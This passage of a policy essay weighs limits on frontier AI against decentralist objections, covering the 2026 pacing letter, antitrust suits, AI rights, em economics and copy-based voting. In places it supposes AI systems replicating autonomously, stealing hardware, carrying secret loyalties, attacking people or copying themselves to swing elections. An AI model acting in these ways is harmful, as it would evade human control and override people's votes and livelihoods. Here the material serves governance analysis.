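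In the second half of 2026, leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own progress, and critics accused them of capture. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown; *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something governments could use if slowing down ever became necessary.

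Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. He also noted that Anthropic had not signed a separate letter defending open-weight models, although the company said it had never advocated banning them.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading laboratory, letting laboratories in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking some form of coordination with China. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. President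 Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. China Daily, a state newspaper, likened the plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Smaller companies objected that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. His institute develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates and estimates that its own model is about six months behind the best. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. The American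 Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and adds that costly rules would stifle new companies.

These critics have commercial or political interests too, and whether they are right depends on the rule:

| Rule | Leading companies | A company six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train new models | Keep their lead | Stays six months behind |
| Nobody may exceed today's best models | Stop advancing | Can catch up |
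| Every developer must pay for the same tests | Can spread the cost over large sales | Pays a larger share of its revenue |
| Evaluators work only inside leading laboratories | Carry the burden | Carries none |

Bellamy's complaint is correct about a ban on all new training, but not about a ceiling on capability, which would let his institute close the gap. Hanson likewise expects others to catch up with restrained leaders. Frosst's complaint fits a private agreement less well, because a deal among four leaders wouldn't bind Cohere. The deal would still hurt Cohere if the leaders used the delay to sign up customers or persuaded the government to extend the rules to everyone.

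Subscribers to the companies' chatbots objected on other grounds. On 18 September four of them sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition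 is too dangerous".

The US Supreme Court sided with this principle in 1978, when it rejected the defence of a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Amodei seems to have foreseen the difficulty, since he asked the government in his essay for a narrow waiver that would let laboratories discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver.

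A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI's safety rules, as revised in 2025, allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. An agreement among companies could solve this problem, but it would have the same structure as an agreement to raise prices, in which every seller gains if all hold back and each is tempted to cheat. A safety agreement differs from a cartel if it benefits people outside it, and sellers are badly placed to judge whether it does. This is a good reason for a public authority to approve any such agreement, which Amodei also asked for, at least in part.

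The dispute was still unresolved in November. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on the 16th that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but the ruling didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law. Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed nearly the opposite suit. They asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures caught up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

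Amodei had by then published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation. Democrats won control of Congress that month, but a law would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are reachable but overriding a veto would be hard. The letter and the essay had produced much argument about limits but no binding American law to pace frontier AI development.

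### If the world is already vulnerable

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known reply to fears of central control. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made them from sand in a kitchen.

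Bostrom hypothesizes that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause destruction. If an AI system that anyone can copy were a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, defending the existing distribution of power would mean accepting disaster. As an extreme remedy, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while software and human monitors look for people preparing an attack.

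Bostrom doesn't recommend building such a surveillance system, and he accepts that it could help a despot. He concludes only that his hypothesis gives some reason to develop the capacity for preventive policing and global governance, which other considerations may outweigh. His reply weakens the common decentralist argument that the dangers of power are enough to rule out limits on competition, however dangerous competition is. It is less useful for choosing a policy now, because nobody has shown that today's AI is a black ball. His remedy also needs AI to monitor everyone, and that AI might be the most dangerous system of all.

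### Limiting the enforcer

Other advocates of limits acknowledge the danger and propose ways to reduce it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most capable systems. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Hadshar propose an American-led project modelled on the international consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Other countries would get a share of control in exchange for their support, so no single government would own the result.

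These checks work only if no one person can appoint, pay and dismiss everyone who carries them out. Critics have raised this problem with Amodei's embedded evaluators. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would select them, and the American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large would give Accenture a reason to be lenient.

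A different approach is to limit what the enforcer may do. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a night-watchman state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud. A night-watchman for AI would stop systems from attacking people, stealing model weights or taking over other people's computers, and otherwise leave them to compete. Commenters on Hanson's post mention the idea, and one compares it to "blue goo", an older proposal for microscopic machines that police other microscopic machines.

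A night-watchman would stop most of the autonomous replication that worries security agencies, because an escaped copy usually has to steal the hardware it runs on. It would also protect property, which Shulman's patient colonists need to postpone spending on what they care about. But it would do little to stop peaceful competition from eroding values.

To stop violence by the most powerful AI systems, even a night-watchman with a narrow mandate would have to be stronger than any of them, and whoever captured it could ignore the mandate. Nozick's state at least faced other states and citizens who could resist. A global night-watchman therefore needs the same internal checks as any other central project, although a short list of permitted actions should make abuses easier to notice.

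### When competition concentrates power

These objections assume that power stays dispersed if nobody imposes limits, but it may not. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he worries less about rogue superintelligence than about a few companies with extremely powerful AI and an enfeebled public. He supports a pause for that reason. He also opposes research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, since the creators might be the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly thinks that an unregulated race among a handful of companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he doesn't want Amodei to run the alternative.

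Buterin's *Balance of Power* (December 2025) raises a similar worry from the decentralist side. He fears powerful companies as well as powerful governments, and argues that technology strengthens economies of scale, so the biggest organizations pull further ahead unless something makes their knowledge and tools spread. He would encourage that spread instead of giving a central authority more control. The secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe could also arise inside a private company that no government supervised.

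Limits can also concentrate power by accident. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that an abrupt advance might follow a pause and could leave one or a few AI systems with immense power. The risk added by limits is therefore the chance of lasting tyranny with them minus the chance without them. If those chances are 8 and 5 percent, limits add only 3 percentage points, and if competition would have produced the more dangerous monopoly, they may add nothing.

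### Comparing the two risks

Suppose that limits reduce the chance of a competitive disaster by d percentage points if enforcement works, and that it works with probability e. Setting up the enforcer adds t points to the chance of lasting tyranny. If L_c is the loss from a competitive disaster and L_t the loss from tyranny, limits are worth having when

e × d × L_c > t × L_t.

The numbers below are illustrative. They start from limits that reduce the chance of disaster by 10 points and add 6 points of tyranny.

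| Assumption | Benefit of limits | Cost of limits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement works and the losses are equal | 10 | 6 | Limits |
| Enforcement works half the time and the risk of tyranny stays | 5 | 6 | No limits |
| Enforcement works half the time and the risk of tyranny also halves | 5 | 3 | Limits |
| Enforcement works and tyranny is twice as bad | 10 | 12 | No limits |

If the losses are equal, enforcement has to work at least 60 percent of the time. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the risk of tyranny falls when enforcement fails. The risk would fall if enforcement failed because governments never built the apparatus. It would remain if, as decentralists expect, they built one that could oppress ordinary citizens but couldn't find every hidden copy of an AI system.

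People also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. A commenter, by contrast, asked Hanson why a bureaucracy that stifled growth for centuries would be worse than the collapse of civilization. Both can be right, because a stifling bureaucracy isn't a totalitarian state, and a competitive disaster might be anything from a slow loss of art and leisure to the death of everyone. Hanson calls the size of the danger from escaped AI the key question. In a comment that appears to be his, he estimates a low chance that AI will kill all humans soon, so he considers that danger small whatever he thinks of regulators.

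The comparison also changes if partial control is an option. Suppose a narrow ban on autonomous replication, enforced by many countries and cloud companies, reduces the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points if it works and raises the chance of tyranny by half a point. Central control of all copying reduces the chance of disaster by the full 10 points if it works and raises the chance of tyranny by 6. The narrow ban is worthwhile if it works one time in six. Moving from the ban to central control reduces the chance of disaster by up to 7 more points but raises the chance of tyranny by another 5.5, so it is worthwhile only if the extra enforcement works about four times out of five.

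## Liberal and pluralist objections to central control

Some decentralists would reject central control over AI replication even if the enforcer were honest, competent and certain to stay that way, because it would still decide for everyone which AI systems may exist. Liberals object that the enforcer couldn't know enough to choose well, would have no right to impose its choice on people who disagree, and might wrong the AI systems themselves.

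### What a planner can't know

The objection about knowledge comes from an argument against central planning of the economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge isn't scientific. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily. Nobody can send them to a planner as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the person on the spot. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

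1. Whether an AI variant is worth having depends on local circumstances and on what its users want.
2. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and most of it never reaches a central authority.
3. People who are free to choose, copy and alter AI systems act on what they know, and prices carry the essentials to everyone else.

If these are true, an authority that decides which variants may exist will usually choose worse than the people who use them.

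Hayek explained the role of prices with the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why it has become scarce. Similarly, if a chip factory burned down, running AI would cost more, and a school in Nairobi and a bank in Lyon would each drop the uses it valued least. An authority that rationed copies of AI systems would itself have to weigh the school's tutor against the bank's fraud detector.

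The Granite 3.1 family tree illustrates how hard it is to predict which models developers will build on. They built on only two of Granite's eighteen direct descendants. A regulator who licensed two of the eighteen at random would have had a 22 percent chance of including at least one of those two, and less than a 1 percent chance of choosing both. A real regulator would do better than chance, and developers' decision to build on a model doesn't show that it was good for anyone else.

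Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. Whether a model can break into computers and install itself there is largely a scientific question, and AISI's replication tests already address parts of it. A narrow ban on autonomous replication relies mostly on such scientific knowledge. Hayek's argument counts much more heavily against central control of all copying, which would require officials to judge what each of Granite's 146 descendants is for.

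Hayek's argument also takes it for granted who belongs to society. It explains how a population can coordinate but offers little basis for deciding which populations should exist. Hayek wanted to make the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and the individuals were people. If AI agents owned 90 percent of the wealth and spent it at the same rate as people, markets would direct about 90 percent of production towards what the agents wanted, and prices would still reflect scarcity accurately.

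AI might weaken the premise that nobody can gather dispersed knowledge. In one essay, Cosmos Institute argues that no central authority, human or artificial, could collect it, because so much of it lies in habits that people can't put into words, but also suggests that AI agents taking part in markets could absorb some of this tacit knowledge. If copies of one system worked in a million offices and shared what they learned, their owner would know much that Hayek thought no single mind could know. The owner would still have trouble learning what people want, since people often find that out only by choosing.

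The objection also applies to limits that the industry plans itself. Hayek called industry planning a halfway house, "about which many people talk but which few like when they see it". An agreement among four leading laboratories on how fast AI may improve would be an example.

### Putting decisions where the knowledge is

Some market liberals conclude that governments should police conduct without restricting the models themselves. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would rely on companies that sell access to AI, because they can see how customers pay and what they ask for. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An outside regulator would probably not notice this activity, which averaged about 670 exchanges per account. But no company monitors an open-weight model that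 someone runs on their own machine, and Stout wants such models to spread because they offer cheap protection against attacks.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* considers who should decide when neither the market nor a single regulator can. It criticizes groups such as the AI Now Institute that want to give affected communities authority over AI. It argues that these groups rarely define the community and have no safeguard against capture by the activists and professionals who turn up to meetings. It also argues that small communities can't pay for computing infrastructure or settle disputes over data without help from higher-level institutions.

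Cosmos Institute prefers the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules, bore the consequences and monitored one another, and so learned whether the rules worked. For AI in cancer medicine, this approach would give oncologists authority, and insurers and hospital buyers could also reject unsafe tools. One reader objected that a profession may call a technology unsafe because it threatens jobs, as taxi drivers might with driverless cars.

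These conditions fit many uses of AI much better than they fit replication. An oncologist can tell whether a system reads scans well, but her expertise doesn't help her judge whether it could copy itself onto another hospital's servers. Anyone it harmed there would have had no part in choosing it. Cosmos Institute accepts that the security of frontier model weights and thresholds for some dangerous capabilities need national or international coordination. It compares this to eastern Spain, where irrigators' associations share out the water within each canal and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. A ban on autonomous replication could be one of the few rules made at the top of such a system, with most decisions about AI left to lower-level bodies.

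### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a wise authority should let people try ways of living that it thinks mistaken. People are fallible, so the authority may be wrong. They also differ, so a life that suits one person may make another miserable. And they learn which ways of life are good largely by watching others try them. If an authority forbids a new kind of AI, or a new way of living with one, everyone loses the chance to learn from the result. Cosmos Institute cites the doctors who rejected handwashing and the governments that denied women the vote as examples of how confident people can be when they are wrong.

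Mill allowed society to coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. An AI system that takes over other people's computers harms those people, so his principle permits a ban on releasing one. Value erosion is a harder case, because one lineage can displace another without attacking it. Mill seems to side with the decentralists here, since he wrote that people who lose out in an overcrowded profession have no right to protection from their rivals unless the rivals used force, fraud or treachery. But he held this because he thought open competition serves the general interest, and advocates of limits deny that competition among AI systems does.

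Mill also argued that in an overpopulated country, having more than a very small number of children wrongs everyone who lives by their labour, because it drives down wages. He thought a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry until they showed they could support a family. Few liberals would accept such a law today, but the reasoning applies with more force to software that can copy itself in minutes and compete for the same work.

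Experiments in living also teach people something only if they can judge the results and stop when things go badly. When a commune fails, its members go home and others learn from it. A self-sustaining AI lineage might continue after everyone had decided it was a mistake. Selection would also spread whichever way of life left the most copies, whatever people had learned about it. Mill's argument therefore supports trials that people can abandon more strongly than trials that may become permanent. The argument counts equally against an authority that permits only one approved lineage, since that would end the experiments too.

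### Justifying power to people who disagree

The philosopher John Rawls, writing in a later liberal tradition, argued that free people will always disagree about religion and about what makes a life good, even if they reason carefully. On his view, political power is legitimate only if citizens could reasonably accept the grounds for its basic rules without giving up their own beliefs about these matters. An authority that suppresses AI evolution to preserve art, friendship or human rule relies on a particular view of which future is good. Someone who sees AI as a worthy successor to humanity, or who hopes to merge with it, would have to obey for the sake of values they don't share.

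*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, also objects to benevolent control. Amodei has suggested, very tentatively, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. The essay compares this to parents rewarding and punishing their children. It argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded laboratory or a well-aligned AI. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, feared a mild and attentive state that kept its citizens in "perpetual childhood", because people who never make decisions lose the ability to make them.

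How much this objection rules out depends on the reason for a limit. People of almost every religion and philosophy want to keep rogue software out of hospital computers, which is enough to justify a ban on autonomous replication. A law that keeps people in charge of companies because human rule is good in itself is much harder to justify to those who disagree. Its supporters might do better to argue that people who lose their jobs and influence also lose the means to protect whatever else they care about, a reason that even someone who wants to merge with AI could accept.

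The absence of limits isn't neutral either. Courts and police would enforce the contracts and property rights that the winners of an evolutionary future relied on, and the losers could demand a justification for that. Rawls's test depends on what reasonable people could accept, and both sides can claim to be reasonable. It doesn't give every objector a veto, since no law could then pass. *All Watched Over* allows for safeguards, provided people look at the evidence for both the dangers and the remedies, and notes that there were real Soviet spies during the McCarthy years.

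### Whether AI systems have a claim to reproduce

Human beings may not be the only ones to whom an authority owes a justification. If AI systems have interests of their own, controlling their reproduction might wrong them. This argument also has three premises:

1. Some AI systems have moral standing, or will have it, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake.
2. Preventing such a system from reproducing sets back one of its important interests.
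3. Anyone who sets back an important interest of a being with moral standing owes it a justification.

The conclusion is modest, because a good justification may exist. The first premise is uncertain because some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral standing, while others think a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Scientists also have no agreed way to detect either in a machine.

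The second premise is weaker, because the reasons for protecting human reproduction may not apply to AI systems. Forced sterilization violates the body, raising children is central to many people's lives, and states have used such powers against people they despised. In 1942, in a case about sterilizing criminals, the US Supreme Court called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man". Refusing to run another copy of a program doesn't violate anyone's body, and developers might be able to train AI systems not to want copies. Such training is an uncomfortable remedy, though, since people would rightly object to a government that trained a minority not to want children.

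It is also unclear what would count as reproduction. A company may start ten thousand copies of a model in the morning and stop them all at night. If starting a copy counts as a birth, stopping it may count as a death, and ordinary use of AI becomes a moral catastrophe. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* similarly criticizes proposals by Shulman and Bostrom for adapting human rights to beings that may not fit the idea of a person behind those rights.

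### Rights for the sake of human safety

One case for AI rights doesn't depend on moral standing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which rights would make capable AI systems with goals of their own less likely to attack people. In their model, people and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack, even though both would get more if neither did.

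A small change in payoffs can determine whether a right not to be deleted would help. Suppose the right transfers 1,500 points from people to AI systems that obey while people exploit them. The AI systems then get 1,500 by obeying, which beats the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500. But if a lone attacker got only 3,999 points, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI systems alone. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise to give up so much.

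Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, which corporations already have. These rights would let AI systems trade with people. Trade benefits both sides, so each would have something to lose from a war that ended it. They expect this incentive to last until AI systems could defeat people with almost no loss to themselves, or until people had nothing left to offer them.

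Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Raising a child takes years, while copying an AI system is as easy as copying a file. If AI systems could replicate without oversight, they might soon outnumber people many times over, and copies that worked together might no longer gain more from trade than from conflict. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy, but they take no firm view on voting rights.

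A decentralist who cites this work in favour of AI rights is therefore citing an argument for limits on replication. Advocates of limits, however, cannot use it to show that such limits do not wrong AI systems, because Salib and Goldstein judge rights only by their effect on human safety and accept that AI welfare may eventually matter morally.

### One agent, a million copies

Copying causes difficulties even for someone who fully accepts the moral claim. A country of 10 million adults might recognize one AI agent as a person with all the rights of a citizen, and the agent might then make a million copies of itself.

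The agent's right to own property causes the least trouble. If the agent had $1 million and shared it equally with its million copies, each would have about a dollar, and nobody else would be poorer. Benefits that the law gives to each person cause more trouble, because their total grows with the number of copies. If the first $10,000 of everyone's income is tax-free, the copies can together earn $10 billion without paying tax.

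Copying is a more serious problem when the copies can vote. Suppose humans split 5.2 million to 4.8 million, and an AI agent's million copies all vote for the losing side. That side now wins by 600,000. If a copy costs a dollar an hour to run, roughly the reported cost of one recent agent, and needs to exist for only an hour to vote, the agent has bought the election for $1 million. If copies had to run for eighteen years before voting, as children do, the price would be about $158 billion.

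Now suppose that the government divides $100 billion a year equally among all persons. Each human adult received $10,000 before the copying, and a million copies reduce this to about $9,090. If the cost of running a copy later falls to $500 a year, the agent gains from making more copies until the payment also falls to $500. For a fund of B, a human population of N and a running cost of c, copying stops paying when the number of copies reaches

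B/c − N.

In this case that is 190 million copies. People then receive $500 a year each, which would not keep any of them alive.

Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, trace such problems to the fact that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they conclude that democracy would have to change or humans would become a tiny minority, and that an equal basic income could fall below what a human needs to live.

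Several rules could prevent this, but each has a cost:

| Rule for copies | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy gets a full vote and payment | Nothing | Whoever copies most wins elections and takes most of the fund |
| Copies get no vote or payment | Bought elections and a drained fund | A growing class of persons with no say |
| All copies share one vote and one payment | Most of the gain from copying | Copies that grow apart over decades still share one vote |
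| Copies get full rights after eighteen years | Sudden takeovers | A patient agent wins eighteen years later |
| Each new copy needs a licence | Both problems, if enforcement works | Someone has to decide who may copy |

None of these rules combines free copying, equal rights for every copy, and protection for people's share of votes and income, so a liberal has to give up one of the three. Only a limit on copying preserves equal rights for everyone who exists without greatly reducing existing people's share. *Ideas wanted*, an early forum post about democracy among ems (brain emulations), asked what "one person, one vote" would mean in a world of copies. A commenter pointed out that giving every copy a vote would itself greatly restrict legal copying.

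*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* separates two ways digital minds could outweigh people. A million copies may together have a stronger claim than one person, even if no single copy does. Someone who thinks that justice requires comparing individuals one at a time could therefore protect that person's basic needs against the larger group. This approach doesn't help with elections, because counting votes means adding up individual claims.

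### What liberal institutions depend on

The copying example supports a reply to all of these objections. Liberal institutions may work only among beings who have roughly equal power and reproduce slowly. If AI ended those conditions, refusing on liberal grounds to limit replication at all could destroy the institutions that put liberal principles into practice.

Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others, so everyone has a reason to accept common rules. David Hume wrote that if people lived among rational creatures too weak to resist them, they would owe those creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and the creatures could have no property. If AI became powerful enough, people could be in the position of those creatures.

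The history of war offers some support for this view. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues connect the internal structure of states to the weapons they relied on. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could rule everyone else. Iron weapons were cheap enough to equip large numbers of people. Armoured knights later concentrated power again, until firearms restored the importance of mass armies. Rulers who depend on large numbers of people have a reason to treat them well, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects machines to remove that reason.

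Slow reproduction gives people time to adjust. If a group makes up 1 percent of a population and grows by 4 percent a year while everyone else grows by 1 percent, it needs about 157 years to become half. In that time, other people can debate with its members, intermarry with them and amend the constitution. An AI population that doubled every month while human numbers stayed the same would go from 1 percent to half of the combined population in under seven months.

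Liberal societies already protect people who have little power, such as young children and severely disabled people. They also accommodate corporations, which can be far richer than any citizen. A lawyer can set up a hundred corporations in a week, but corporations can't vote in national elections. This suggests that liberal law can survive large inequalities if it gives different rights to different kinds of legal person. The precedent is imperfect, because people own and run corporations and have usually been able to change the laws that govern them.

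Liberals often rely on divided power to deal with such inequalities. *All Watched Over* credits checks and balances for America's survival, and Cosmos Institute wants AI laboratories to answer to licensing bodies, insurers and buyers at once. But these checks must be independent. Suppose five bodies each miss a certain kind of abuse 10 percent of the time. All five will miss it in one case in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent, but in one case in ten if they all rely on copies of the same AI system and overlook the same things. A limit on how far one lineage of AI systems may spread through public institutions would therefore protect the division of power that these liberals want.

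A liberal can accept such a limit, or a general ban on autonomous replication, without letting officials decide which variants deserve to exist. But even this is uncomfortable if some AI systems have moral standing, because people would be keeping another kind of being few in number to stay in control, as human majorities have done to minorities they feared. Fast copying gives people better grounds for fear, but it doesn't settle how many AI systems they must allow, or who should speak for those systems when people decide.

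## The economic defence of a competitive em economy

Hanson has argued since 1994 that a world of unlimited copying could be a good one, which doesn't follow from objections to limits on copying. He expects wages in such a world to collapse, but also expects so much new wealth that almost everyone could gain. He wrote about ems, which are software copies of particular people, but much of the economics applies to any AI system that can do a person's job and costs little to copy.

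### Why wages fall to the cost of a copy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has become software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her training and could start work at once, but she would keep her job, her possessions and her spouse. She might agree if she thought the copy would earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages were well above that level, the copy could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its pay.

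Anyone who reasons like her keeps making copies until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest income that a copy will accept. Most ems may refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones are enough to push pay down this far if they can't agree to keep wages high. A large share of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person. Lenders push pay down further by looking for capable people who will accept a hard life, since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects competition to eliminate spending on "frills" that don't make an em more productive.

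In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available, there would be enough competition to keep almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. In a comment under a blog review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that ems would typically live about 10 percent above subsistence. The book generally assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so it describes what would happen without limits but doesn't predict that nobody will impose them.

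### An economy of a thousand workers

Take an economy of 1,000 people who each earn $60,000 a year. Wages make up two thirds of all income, roughly the share in rich countries, and the rest goes to the owners of other capital, such as land, buildings and machines. Now an em becomes available that can do the same work and costs $6,000 a year to run. The first employer to use one saves $54,000 a year, so others pay for more copies. Each extra worker adds less than the one before because they all share the same land and machines. If the amount of other capital stays fixed, a standard model makes output Y grow with the two-thirds power of the number of workers L. The wage w is then

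w = (2/3)Y/L, which is proportional to L^(−1/3).

Copying stops paying when the wage reaches $6,000. That is a tenfold fall, which takes a thousandfold increase in the number of workers.

| | Workers | Wage | Total output | Total wages | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ems | 1,000 | $60,000 | $90 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| A copy costs $6,000 | 1 million | $6,000 | $9 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
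| A copy costs $3,000 | 8 million | $3,000 | $36 billion | $24 billion | $12 billion |
| A copy costs $6,000, but a law allows only 10,000 workers | 10,000 | $27,850 | $418 million | $278 million | $139 million |

The copies spend almost all of their $6 billion on hardware, energy and cooling. The owners of other capital gain most, since their income rises a hundredfold. A person with nothing to sell but labour loses $54,000 a year and may not be able to live on what is left. But if the 1,000 people jointly own 2 percent of the other capital, the income each gets from it rises from $600 to $60,000, which equals the old wage.

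When the cost of hardware halves, each copy briefly earns twice what it costs to run. More copies are made until the wage falls to $3,000, when there are eight times as many workers. The copies are no better off, because their pay and costs have both halved. Owners of other capital receive four times as much as before, but anyone who bought hardware at the old price can charge only half the rent.

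These multiples depend on labour's share of income. If that share were half instead of two thirds, the same fall in wages would take 100 times as many workers and raise output only tenfold. Wages wouldn't fall if land and machines multiplied as fast as copies. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that land and machines probably wouldn't keep up. Doubling the American railway network would take a huge effort and a slow permitting process, while the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years.

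Other economists are less sure about wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. Hanson expects the share of income paid as wages to rise, but he counts ems as workers, so the two views differ less than they seem to. In the example, wages remain two thirds of income, but the original 1,000 people would earn less than 0.1 percent of total income by working.

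### Hanson's projections for growth

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. World output has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change made growth some 60 to 250 times faster. He projects that if human-level machines caused another such speedup, the economy would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so he projects faster growth than his figures imply.

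*The Age of Em* estimates that the em economy would double about every month, making it 4,096 times larger in a year. Hanson projects that billions or perhaps trillions of ems would live in a few dense cities, typically thinking 1,000 times faster than a human. At that speed a month would feel like 83 years, so the economy's growth would seem slow to ems. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it.

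Hanson's main economic reason for expecting the economy to double monthly is that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, whereas raising and educating a person takes about two decades. In Econlib (2016), Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Philip Trammell told Epoch AI that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit, since any number of engineers can do only so much for an assembly line in five minutes. That limit matters less for Hanson's forecast than for others, because he expects growth to come mainly from more workers and less from new ideas. The historical pattern is weak support for so precise a number because it rests on two transitions. The wage argument doesn't depend on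 monthly doubling, since wages would fall to the cost of a copy even if the economy took ten years to double.

Hanson's forecast that ems would arrive before ordinary software reached human abilities is also out of date. In a talk that shares the book's title, *The Age of Em*, he based it on what veteran AI researchers usually told him, which was that their field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities in 20 years. At that rate, ordinary software would take two to four centuries to get there. By 2026 AI agents were already doing some paid work, and nobody had emulated a human brain. Hanson's arithmetic of wages applies to these agents too, but his claims about how workers would feel and whom they would befriend depend on the workers being copies of people.

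### Whether a life near subsistence is worth living

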